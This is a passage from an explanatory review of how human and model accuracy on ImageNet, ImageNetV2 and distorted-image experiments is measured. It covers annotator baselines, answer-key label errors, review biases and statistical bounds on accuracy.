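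E, the best person on the original photographs, scored 1.8 points higher than FixRes. The 95% intervals around their scores overlap, but McNemar's paired test gives p = 0.037, meaning a split this uneven would have a 3.7% probability if the two were equally accurate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because E was picked as the highest scorer of five people. A standard correction for that multiplies the probability by five, to about 19%. Shankar and colleagues reasonably describe the latest models as on a par with their best person.

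The evidence for a human lead is much stronger on ImageNetV2. B ranked fourth of the five people there, and the paired test between B and FixRes gives p = 0.0002.

The human scores were steady, but with 1,000 photographs in each set, each person's drop is uncertain by about 1.5 to 2.4 points either way, so people may have found the new photographs slightly harder. A five-point drop, which every model showed, is still well outside that range for all five people.

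The results also bear on the claims made in 2015, because by Shankar and colleagues' measure, the models of early 2015 were 3 to 9 percentage points less accurate than these five people.

### People missed dogs and models missed everyday objects

ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 118 dog breeds, 292 other kinds of organism, and 590 kinds of object. Shankar and colleagues recalculated the scores without the dogs, and then for objects only.

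| | No dogs, original | No dogs, ImageNetV2 | Objects only, original | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 94.2% | 93.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 96.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| FixRes | 96.0% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

Every person beat FixRes on photographs of objects in both sets. Even A, who trailed it by 3.6 points across all the original photographs, led by two points on those of objects. The best person's lead on objects was 4.1 points in the original set and 10.7 in the new one.

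Leaving out the dogs raised the people's accuracy by almost two points on average. To check whether removing any categories would have the same effect, Shankar and colleagues removed 118 at random, 1,000 times over, and never saw changes as large. The published percentages allow a rough breakdown of the errors on the original photographs. E made 27 errors, about 16 on dogs and 7 on objects. FixRes made about 45, with about 10 on dogs and 30 on objects.

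The photographs that every person or every model got wrong show the same pattern. Of the ten that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two photographs were in both sets, and both showed dogs.

The five participants had trained for about two months and could ask a dog judge for advice, but they were still amateurs at identifying breeds. No kennel-club judge was tested, so a model that outscores the participants on breeds may still be worse than an expert. The participants needed little training to recognise everyday objects such as cups. The difficulty with objects is mainly remembering that a category is on the list, and a searchable menu largely solves that.

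The overall score therefore depends on how many dogs the test contains. ImageNet's makers included 118 breeds, and people would have done better relative to the models if there had been fewer. Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting scores for dogs, other animals and objects separately, which would let readers see this effect.

People also seemed to know which photographs were hard. On the roughly three-quarters of photographs where the median person took a minute or less, all five people scored at least 97.5% on both sets. FixRes also did better on these photographs, at 96.2% and 92.3%, so the time people spend on a photograph partly predicts whether models will get it wrong.

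### The annotators were also the authors

All five people tested were among the paper's six authors. Shankar and colleagues say they found it hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of photographs. Karpathy had the same difficulty in 2014. Four of the six authors had made ImageNetV2, so at least three of the five people tested had helped to create half of the test.

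Authors probably try harder than paid strangers, which suits a baseline meant to show what trained people can do, but they also have an interest in the result. Shuffling the two sets together limited the effect of that interest, because people who don't know which set a photograph comes from can't take more care over one set. The blind review afterwards made it harder for people to favour their own answers.

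A, B and C may also have had an advantage because they had seen the test photographs and their labels during the first review. As precautions, Shankar and colleagues kept the three away from the data for six months before training began and added D and E, who had never seen the test photographs. A, B and C averaged 94.3% on the original photographs and 93.9% on ImageNetV2, against 96.5% and 95.7% for D and E, which suggests that memory didn't help much. Two newcomers are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the main findings hold for D and E alone. Both beat FixRes on both sets (D by only 0.2 points on the original), and both lost less than a point on the new photographs.

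A more serious concern is that the people who took the test also marked it. They had trained together and written a shared guide, so if they had settled on a mistaken way to tell two beetles apart, all five might have given the wrong answer and then accepted it as correct. Blind review doesn't prevent this. Such mistakes would raise human scores on the old and new photographs about equally. They therefore cast more doubt on the two-point human lead on the old photographs than on the finding that human scores fell by less than one point on the new ones while model scores fell by more than five. The problem also matters less for objects, which few people need a guide to identify. Reviewers from outside the group could have removed the doubt.

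Nobody without training took the test, and the design doesn't correct for that. Shankar and colleagues expected untrained people to score lower, but left to future work whether their scores would be as steady between the two sets as trained people's. The earlier result on CIFAR-10 suggests that they might be, but CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, which people can keep in mind without training. The five people tested were highly motivated researchers with a reference book, so we can infer little from their scores about how people in general would do. Those scores aren't the highest people could reach either, since Shankar and colleagues thought longer training would raise them.

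### Does the drop come from photographs with several valid labels?

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for the models' drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. If the new photographs more often show objects from several ImageNet classes, top-1 scoring will more often mark a sensible answer wrong. Accuracy would then fall even if the models recognised objects as well as before.

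They compared 315 models on both sets, using expanded answer keys from other projects. In those keys, about 16% of the original photographs had more than one valid label, compared with 48% in ImageNetV2. Under top-1 scoring, the models lost roughly 6 to 14 points on the new photographs. When any valid label counted, the loss ranged from 0 to 11 points and was below one point for 78 models.

They also tried a score of their own, which gives a model as many guesses as the photograph has labels and checks how well the guesses match the full set of labels. With this score, the loss ranged from 0 to 6 points. The score groups photographs by their number of labels and gives each group equal weight in the average. In the original set, the 161 photographs with five labels count as much as the 39,394 with one, so the result is weak evidence about performance on a typical photograph.

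The larger difficulty is that the two answer keys came from different projects. Annotators who look harder find more objects and so accept more labels, which makes the test easier. If the ImageNetV2 annotators were more thorough, some of the shrinkage comes from more lenient marking of the new photographs.

Relabelling projects provide good evidence that thoroughness matters this much. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole original validation set and found several valid labels on 33.3% of the photographs. Four earlier projects had found between 11.0% and 21.6% for the same set. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object, but gave this up because the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier relabelling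 of 625 of the categories, which put the share for those categories at roughly 40%.

Shankar and colleagues had the same people review 1,000 photographs from each set. Anzaku and colleagues report that 30.0% of the old photographs and 34.4% of the new ones in these samples had several valid labels. The difference is about 4 points, compared with 32 points between the two separate keys. Anzaku and colleagues object that these are samples, whereas they used the full sets, but the sampling error for each figure is only about three points either way.

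With this common key, and with any valid label accepted, the models still scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones. So multiple labels probably explain a good part of the 11 to 14 points lost under top-1 scoring, perhaps about half, but not the rest. The remaining drop is large relative to the error rates, with FixRes's more than doubling from 4.5% on the old photographs to 10.4% on the new ones.

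Anzaku and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that models do at least as well on ImageNetV2, on average, as on the original ImageNet. Many models still lost several points under both of the paper's alternative scores, and the researchers acknowledge that a difference remained among photographs with the same number of labels.

The explanation based on noisy selection frequencies fits the human results better. Under that explanation, the new photographs are less obvious examples of their categories, but not necessarily harder for everyone. Crowd workers confirmed the labels of the new photographs less often and models made more mistakes on them, but five trained people with time and a reference book did about as well as on the old ones.

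### Models on ImageNetV2 since 2020

A model can improve on ImageNetV2 by becoming more accurate on photographs in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) wanted to distinguish this from a gain in robustness to new photographs. Suppose one model scores 80% on the original photographs and 75% on new ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

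Taori and colleagues first fitted a curve through the scores of 78 ordinary models, which predicts the accuracy on new photographs from the accuracy on old ones. They then defined a model's effective robustness ρ as its distance above that curve:

ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy that the curve predicts

On ImageNetV2, the ordinary models lay almost exactly on the curve. The full comparison covered 204 models, 86 of them trained or designed to be robust, often using artificially distorted images. Most of these methods didn't help with natural changes in the photographs. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections, which put several models one to two points above the curve. Even this didn't always help. One network trained on 300 million images gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same images lost 0.2. Taori and colleagues cite the five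 people as evidence that a good classifier need not lose any accuracy on ImageNetV2, and a gain of two points was small by that standard.

Models have improved considerably since. The best top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose from 72.2% in Recht and colleagues' comparison to 80.5% by the time of *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021). A version of EVA-02, the most accurate of ten models on the original photographs in Volkov and colleagues' 2026 comparison, reaches 82.4% on ImageNetV2 and 90.0% on the original set. Its accuracy drops 7.6 points from the original set to ImageNetV2, compared with 10.7 points for the best model in 2019. It also scores 2.7 points higher on the new photographs than Recht and colleagues' line would predict, though that line was fitted to models that scored at most 83% on the original ones.

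Other results support the same conclusion. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the internal settings of several versions of one large network. The combined network scored 90.94% on the original photographs and an average of 85.02% on five altered or newly collected test sets, including ImageNetV2. *TuringViT* (2026) compares five recent systems that match photographs to category names without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. They score between 74.7% and 78.0% on ImageNetV2, and the best is well above the 2019 record.

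The model's 82.4% can't be compared directly with E's 96.5%, because the model was scored on top-1 accuracy, which counts many sensible answers as wrong, while E could give any valid label. Some of the labels are also mistaken. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* proposes new labels for 292 of the 10,000 photographs and the removal of another 524. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 have wrong labels, based on how often two very different models agree with each other but not with the given label. That method probably also counts some photographs whose label is right but incomplete.

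A fair update would run current models on the 2,000 photographs that the five people classified and score the models' answers with the same multi-label key. Reviewers would also have to check any new guesses, because a model that correctly identified an object everyone missed in 2020 would otherwise be marked wrong.

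## Errors in the ImageNet answer key

A model can score higher than a perfect observer if the answer key contains mistakes that the model has learned to repeat. If 6% of the labels are wrong, an observer who identifies every object correctly scores 94%. A model that is right on 98% of the correctly labelled photographs (92.1% of the total) and repeats the wrong label on half of the others (another 3%) scores 95.1%. It looks superhuman, although it misidentifies objects in at least 4.9% of the photographs and the observer makes no mistakes.

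For any key, let e be the share of wrong labels, a the model's accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, and r the share of wrong labels that the model repeats:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × r

The perfect observer scores 1 − e. With the numbers above, the model outscores the observer once r passes 31%. A model guessing at random among 1,000 categories would almost never match a wrong label, so a model can reproduce wrong labels this often only if the mistakes follow a pattern.

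### How the collection procedure shaped the labels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) showed in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that many of the error patterns come from how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. Crowd workers only confirmed or rejected the search term that had found each photograph. A worker who couldn't tell the 24 terrier breeds apart would probably accept a photograph of the wrong one, so the search engine's mistakes stayed in the answer key.

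Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from the validation set and asked workers whether the official label and other labels fit, one label at a time. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. A new group of workers then saw the plausible labels side by side, chose one for each object and said which object was the main one. They found objects from more than one category in 2,156 photographs, and in 650 of these the majority named a main object other than the one in the key. For example, the key might list "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, where people see a military uniform as the main object.

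Models still matched the key on these photographs more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. They may have learned that photographs labelled "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms, while those labelled "military uniform" seldom contain the helmet. The workers had no such training, and their choice of main object matched the key on only about 80% of all the photographs, even though the official label was on their short list of options. Using that 80% as a human baseline would understate how well people recognise objects.

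Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 797 validation photographs have exact copies in the training set, always under a different label. This shows how arbitrary the labels can be. Many of these photographs show several objects or a hard-to-identify breed.

### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 validation labels as suspicious, based on a network's predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged label. For 2,916 photographs, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three of the five chose the official label alone. In 597 of these, most workers saw both the official object and another, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong. Nobody checked the labels that the software had not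 flagged.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) checked the labels for the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. Six models suggested labels for each photograph. Where all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it, which left 24,889 photographs for crowd workers. Five workers judged each suggested label, with up to eight labels on the screen at once. The researchers combined the votes using a statistical method that allowed for each worker's error rate. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote. They dropped the 3,163 photographs that ended up with no label.

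They then scored the original labels against the new ones, as if the original labels were a model's predictions. The original labels were 90.02% accurate. Two models trained on them scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%. Predictions from one of these models had been used to propose the new labels, which might have given it a small advantage, but the other model had not been used this way.

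Estimates of the error rate differ widely:

| Relabelling | Who checked the labels | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Crowd workers, flagged photographs only | 5.8% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Seven trained annotators, every photograph | about 12% |
| Beyer and colleagues | Crowd workers, where models disagreed with the key | 15.7% |

The last figure is Guo's (2026) count in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, which compares the two most complete relabellings. By the same method, Volkov and colleagues' labels give an error rate of 11.1%. The two projects agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs, so both reject the same roughly 6% of labels, the figure in the example above, and each also rejects many that the other accepts. Volkov and colleagues found no object from any of the 1,000 categories in 3.8% of the photographs, so no label can be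 right for those.

Wrong labels are most common among the photographs that models fail on. Guo ran 66 classifiers and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. About 61% of these had a wrong label. Researchers often build harder tests by keeping what current models get wrong. On a test made from these photographs, a perfect observer would match less than 40% of the key, so people would score very poorly because of the wrong labels.

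### How often models repeat the mistakes

Beyer and colleagues measured how much models gain by predicting which of several valid labels the answer key lists. They compared the models with a hypothetical observer who knows every valid label for a photograph and picks one at random. On photographs labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, this observer would score 29.9%, while two of the models scored 71.1%. That advantage disappears when any valid label counts as correct.

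Wrong labels are harder to deal with, because accepting extra labels doesn't remove them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* gives enough figures to work out how often models repeat them. Its annotators relabelled 31,250 photographs and found 2,972 where the original label was wrong but the photograph showed another ImageNet object. The table gives the share of these photographs on which each model repeated the rejected label, and the share on which it gave one the annotators accepted.

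| Model | Repeated the rejected label | Gave an accepted label |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained on ImageNet labels | 58% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, a general model for text and images | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL, a general model for text and images | 30% | 39% |

So a model could realistically repeat half of the wrong labels. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the annotators will have mistakenly rejected some correct labels. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern among networks trained on ImageNet. On the mislabelled photographs, large networks repeated the wrong label more often than small ones did, and gave the corrected label less often.

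This explains why correcting the key helps some models more than others. On Volkov and colleagues' new labels, the score of the general model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's rose by 0.05 points. EVA-02's gains from the corrections were nearly cancelled by the credit it lost for answers that had matched the old key's mistakes. People are more like GPT-5.4, since they learn the key's labelling patterns only if they practise on labelled photographs.

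### A panel reviews one model's 676 apparent mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues wanted to know what the best models of 2022 were still getting wrong. They used Shankar and colleagues' multi-label key for 20,000 validation photographs. Their model, ViT-3B, had three billion internal settings and scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes. (The accuracy is an average over categories, so it doesn't follow exactly from the count.)

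The five authors reviewed all 676 photographs. On 221 of them, the model had given an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged it before. Each reviewer judged these answers alone, and the group then discussed any they disagreed on. Sometimes one person had noticed evidence that the other four had missed. In one case the model said "taxi" about a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design. They decided that in 140 of the 221 cases the model was right or the answer key was at fault.

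The reviewers then went through the other 536 apparent mistakes and changed the verdict on 158 more. In total, 298 of ViT-3B's 676 apparent mistakes were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the answer was debatable, or the label was faulty. After the review, the model's accuracy rose to 97.9%.

To compare the models with people, Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best of the five trained labellers, Person E, on the 1,000 original photographs from the 2019 test. E's accuracy rose only from 97.3% to 97.4%. They also reviewed Greedy Soups, the averaged network that Wortsman and colleagues built.

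| | All categories | Animals, plants and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Both models beat the best person, E, overall, which no model had clearly done in 2020. But ViT-3B led by only about four photographs in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. Greedy Soups led by about twelve. If Greedy Soups and E never missed the same photograph, E missed about 26 and the model about 14. A split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if they were equally good. Any shared mistakes would make the evidence for the model somewhat stronger. E led Greedy Soups by about one photograph on objects, so the two are about equal there, and the model's overall lead comes from organisms.

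The panel also identified major mistakes, which it defined as those that a person who understood the categories would find obviously wrong. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes were major. ViT-3B mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. It also called a hammer standing upright outdoors a shovel, and the most similar training photographs all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. Before the review, these roughly 155 major mistakes were mixed in with almost twice as many answers that weren't clear mistakes. Label noise had therefore made the model look weaker than it was and hidden its worst errors.

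Vasudevan and colleagues used these blunders to build ImageNet-M, a set of 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. ViT-3B gets none of them right, because the candidates were drawn from its major mistakes. The best of the newer models they tried got 42 right. Scores on such a set are of little use for judging the models used to choose it. The panel judged that people would get nearly all 68 right, but that is not a measured human baseline.

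Better models may make fewer major errors as a share of their mistakes. Major errors made up 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes and 36% of Greedy Soups', but that difference could easily be chance. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used software instead of the panel to sort the errors of 962 models, and found that the share of severe failures fell clearly as accuracy rose. The software assigns each error the mildest explanation that fits and calls it severe if none does, so a severe error isn't necessarily one that people would find obvious.

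### Whose answers get a second look

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a photograph only if a model's answer disagreed with the key. If the model repeated a wrong label, they didn't review the photograph, and the answer still counted as correct. They acknowledge this limitation. The example with 6% wrong labels illustrates its effect, if we assume that the model answers correctly whenever it doesn't repeat a wrong label.

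| Answer key | Perfect observer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Corrected wherever the model lost a mark | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Corrected wherever the observer lost a mark | 100% | 95.1% |

If reviewers check the model's apparent mistakes, they correct half of the wrong labels, both scores rise by three points, and the model stays ahead. If they check the observer's apparent mistakes instead, they correct all of the wrong labels, and the observer wins by almost five points. The choice of whose mistakes to check can therefore reverse the result, even if the reviewers make no errors.

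Guo measured the effect on ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that one model failed on however the researchers cropped them. When he added Volkov and colleagues' labels to the original accepted answers, the best model gained 8.0 points. When he accepted only the objects that the annotators had found, it gained 1.0 point, which chance could explain. Under this stricter rule, the model lost 13% of its earlier successes because the objects it had named weren't in the photographs.

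Seeing an answer also makes reviewers more likely to accept it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, annotators re-examined the photographs whose original label they had rejected, this time with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous options. GPT-4o's accuracy on these photographs rose from 34% to 55%. Many of the changes were surely right, since the annotators often admitted to a mistake. But they were shown answers from only one other model, SigLIP 2, so the remaining models' answers had no chance to influence them.

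In fairness to Vasudevan and colleagues, Shankar and colleagues had already reviewed E's answers after the 2019 test, whereas nobody had judged the new models' novel answers. Greedy Soups needed its own review for the same reason, and 92 of its 198 novel answers turned out to be right or to concern a faulty label. Leaving such answers unreviewed would have biased the comparison against the models.

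The 158 changed verdicts are harder to defend as a fair comparison, because no panel reconsidered E's mistakes in the same way. If one did, and changed the same 29% of verdicts on E's 26 or so remaining mistakes, E would reach about 98.2%, above ViT-3B and below Greedy Soups. The real gain would probably be smaller, given the earlier review. Vasudevan and colleagues' reviewers also knew which answer was the model's and how confident it had been, whereas the earlier review was blind.

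Researchers can fix this without relabeling everything. For studies in which people code data by hand, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) says that items should be chosen for a second look at random, with known probabilities. The probability can be high where coders disagree, but it must not be zero where they agree. On ImageNet, that would mean also checking a random sample of photographs on which the model matched the key. In the example, about 32 of every 1,000 such photographs would have a wrong label, which is enough to estimate how often the model gets credit for a wrong answer.

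### Bounding accuracy without a correct key

Sometimes no trustworthy key exists and nobody can make one. The limits that Xu and colleagues derive from agreement alone are then useful.

The square-root limit on human accuracy also works when annotators differ in skill. Two annotators with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree at least p₁ × p₂ of the time, provided that one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. Averaging over all pairs, and counting each annotator as agreeing perfectly with themselves, gives the main inequality:

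average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the majority vote. This limit depends on the assumption that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than the majority's. Agreement includes the cases where both are right and the cases where both give the same wrong answer. Accuracy replaces those shared wrong answers with the cases where only the model is right. Under the assumption, these cases are at least as common as the shared wrong answers, so accuracy is at least as high as agreement.

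SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators labelled each of 10,000 items, and any two of them agreed about 77% of the time. Including each annotator's agreement with themselves, the average is (1 + 4 × 0.77) / 5, or about 0.82. Its square root, about 90.4%, is the upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy. The language model SemBERT agreed with the majority on 91.9% of items, so it was probably better than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues mostly leave out self-agreement, which lowers the limit to 87.9%. This lower limit is strictly valid only if the annotators are equally accurate, but moderate differences hardly matter. Using it, they are over 99.9% confident that SemBERT beat the average annotator.

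Smaller tests give much weaker evidence. On 1,821 sentences classified as positive or negative, the best model's agreement was 97.1%, against an upper limit of 93.9% for humans, but the confidence that it had beaten them was at most 62%. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, the best model reached 59.1% against a limit of 66.0%, and the method gave no verdict. People weren't necessarily better on that test, because their true accuracy could be far below the limit.

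Either assumption can fail. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of items but never wrong on the same one, perhaps because one knows dogs and the other birds. They agree on 80% of items, and the square root gives a limit of 89.4%, which is below their actual accuracy of 90%.

The assumption about the model is more worrying for models trained on human labels. In the example with 6% wrong labels, suppose the model repeats 60% of the wrong labels and gives the right answer for 30%, almost exactly as EVA-02 does on the relabelled photographs. It then agrees with the key on 95.7% of photographs but is right on only 93.9%, so the method would overstate the model's accuracy. By the same measures, the assumption holds for Qwen3-VL, but it's unclear whether it holds for GPT-4o. ImageNet's key isn't a majority vote in Xu and colleagues' sense, but a model can still learn a majority's habits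 from it.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, each using 100 computer-generated pictures. Ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape among the 20 to 40 objects in a picture. Both assumptions held, but the models in this test had learned to detect objects in generated pictures and then counted them, so they had little chance to pick up the workers' mistakes.

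Xu and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a small set of items with trusted answers wherever possible. Such a set also allows a direct correction when people mark a model's answers one by one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula. If markers accept a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy θ gets the score

r = s × θ + α × (1 − θ), so θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

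If markers accept 97% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 96% would score 93.5%, and the second formula recovers the 96%. The correction works only if the markers accept this model's right and wrong answers at the same rates as those in the trusted set. If the model's mistakes are unusually plausible, such as naming a closely related breed, the markers will accept more of them and the corrected score will be too high.

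## Distorted images shown to people and models

Three studies used much the same laboratory method to compare people with neural networks on distorted photographs, and the results shifted from favouring people to favouring networks. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) found that people coped better than networks with most distortions. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that the best networks matched or beat people on most of its tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced distortions designed to be new to the networks, and reported that the best networks matched or beat the best person.

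| | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of distorted image | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| Human trials | 82,880 | 85,120 | 11,400 |
| People per type | 3 to 6 | 4 to 10 | about 6 |
| Viewing time | 0.2 seconds, then a mask | 0.2 seconds, then a mask | 2.5 seconds |
| Ready-made models tested | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Who scored higher | People, on most types | Best models, on 12 of 17 | Best models, clearly on 3 of 6 and about level on the rest |

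### Sixteen categories and a fifth of a second

Geirhos and colleagues merged some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 16 that everyone knows, such as dog, car, chair, clock and knife. Participants therefore don't have to tell dog breeds apart or learn a long list of categories, and the response screen shows all 16 as icons, so they have nothing to memorise. Merging also removes many disputes over the answer key, because a Border terrier mislabelled as a Norfolk terrier still counts as a dog.

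A network trained on ImageNet gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories, so the researchers need a rule for turning these into one of 16 answers, each covering a group of categories. In 2018 they added up the probabilities within each group and chose the group with the highest total. This favours large groups, so a network that spread its probability evenly over every category would answer "dog", because that group contains so many breeds. In 2021 they averaged the probabilities within each group instead, which is better when all 16 groups are equally common in the test.

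Each trial in the 2018 experiments lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square marked the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, the photograph appeared for 200, a noise mask covered it for another 200, and the participant then had 1,500 milliseconds to click on an icon. Participants had to guess if they were unsure. A missed response counted as wrong, but only 1.9% of trials had one. Participants sat in a dark room with their chin on a rest, 123 centimetres from a calibrated monitor, so that every photograph, about 6.4 centimetres wide, took up the same part of their field of view.

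### A few careful observers or a crowd

Each participant in a 2018 experiment completed 1,120 or 1,280 trials, which took about 45 minutes without breaks. Psychologists call this a small-N design, in which a few people each complete many trials under close control. The usual alternative is to recruit many people online, who each do a few trials at home.

Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study makes the case for testing people in a laboratory, where experimenters can time an image to the millisecond, calibrate the screen, fix the viewing distance, test everyone's eyesight and make sure participants aren't doing something else at the same time. This control matters more for distorted images than for most tests. A photograph at 3% of its normal contrast may be invisible on a dim laptop, and a web browser may not show an image for exactly 200 milliseconds. The design is also cheap, with payments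 to participants in 2021 totalling €647.50.

Many trials make each person's score precise, with 1,280 trials giving a 95% interval of about 2.4 points either way at a true accuracy of 75%. Testing only a few people leaves more uncertainty about human accuracy in general, as it did with the two ImageNet annotators of 2014. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval around the average of four people extends about 8 points either way, however many trials each person completes. For fifty people, it extends about 1.4 points.

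A handful of observers can therefore show that human vision can cope with a distortion, since one person who manages it is enough. But they are weak evidence of whether the average person does better or worse than a model that scores within a few points of them. The 2018 participants were also all students, aged 19 to 28, and they included one of the paper's authors, who took part in most of the experiments.

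### Networks and unfamiliar noise in 2018

The twelve distortions used in 2018 included removing or reversing the colours, lowering the contrast, blurring, rotating, and adding random noise. Three others of the twelve came from a set of tools that warp an image to resemble something seen from the corner of the eye. The researchers tested three well-known networks, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

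People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People had a small lead on low contrast and on two distortions that alter an image's mix of coarse and fine patterns. They had a larger lead on the other seven, including noise, blur and rotation.

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the study, gives exact figures for one kind of noise. Five people and three networks classified grey, low-contrast photographs with and without moderate noise.

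| | No noise | Moderate noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 scored nine points higher than people on photographs without noise and 31 points lower on noisy ones. Someone who tested only clean photographs could have called it superhuman. The networks also made different kinds of errors from people. When people could hardly see anything, they still spread their guesses over the 16 categories, while one of the 2018 networks labelled almost every very noisy photograph as a bottle.

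Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate network from scratch on each distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, but the advantage hardly carried over to other distortions. In the clearest case, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, was tested on photographs with uniform noise, which makes every pixel a little brighter or darker by a random amount. Its accuracy fell to about 6%, the rate for random guessing.

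More varied training didn't solve the problem. One network trained on eight kinds of image, including images with salt-and-pepper noise, reached high accuracy on all eight. It scored between 11% and 14% on uniform noise, which its training left out, while a network trained on uniform noise scored above 70%.

The researchers write that the two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but they compared the two only informally and never measured human accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. This doesn't affect the main result, because they did measure human accuracy on uniform noise, where the network failed.

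A developer who knows the distortion in advance can thus build a network that outscores people on it, but that score is little evidence of how the network would do on a different distortion. The comparison is also uneven because the networks trained on many thousands of images with the exact distortion, while the people had about ten minutes of practice. Nobody tested how well people would do after long practice on one kind of noise.

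### Better than a glimpse in 2021

By 2021, researchers had trained networks on far larger collections of images, and Geirhos and colleagues tested whether these networks handled distorted images better. They repeated the twelve experiments and added five sets of images, such as sketches and silhouettes, that keep little of a photograph's normal texture. This time all the participants in an experiment saw the same images, so the researchers could compare people and networks image by image. Participants could earn a bonus of up to €15.

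The paper reports 90 participants, summed over 17 experiments. Ten people took part in each of three older experiments whose data the researchers reused, and they were probably the same ten people, counted three times. The human baseline for any one distortion comes from between four and ten people.

The most accurate of the 52 networks, Noisy Student, averaged 82.9% over the 17 sets, well above people. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, scored 73.3% after training on 14 million images, also above the human average. ResNet-50, trained on about one million, scored 55.9%. The amount of training data made the largest difference. The best networks beat people on twelve of the sets, and people did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

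These averages leave out every level of distortion at which people scored below 20%. The rule makes sense for studying which mistakes people make, because guesses reveal little about that, but it may hide part of the networks' lead in accuracy. In the 2017 experiments, VGG-16 still got 17.5% right at 1% contrast, where people were just guessing.

According to the paper, the best models exceed "human feedforward performance", a narrower claim than exceeding human performance. The networks are feedforward, meaning that an image passes through their layers once, from first to last. The brain also has many feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. These may help people make sense of a difficult image if they have enough time. The researchers showed each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, to try to limit people to something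 like a single pass.

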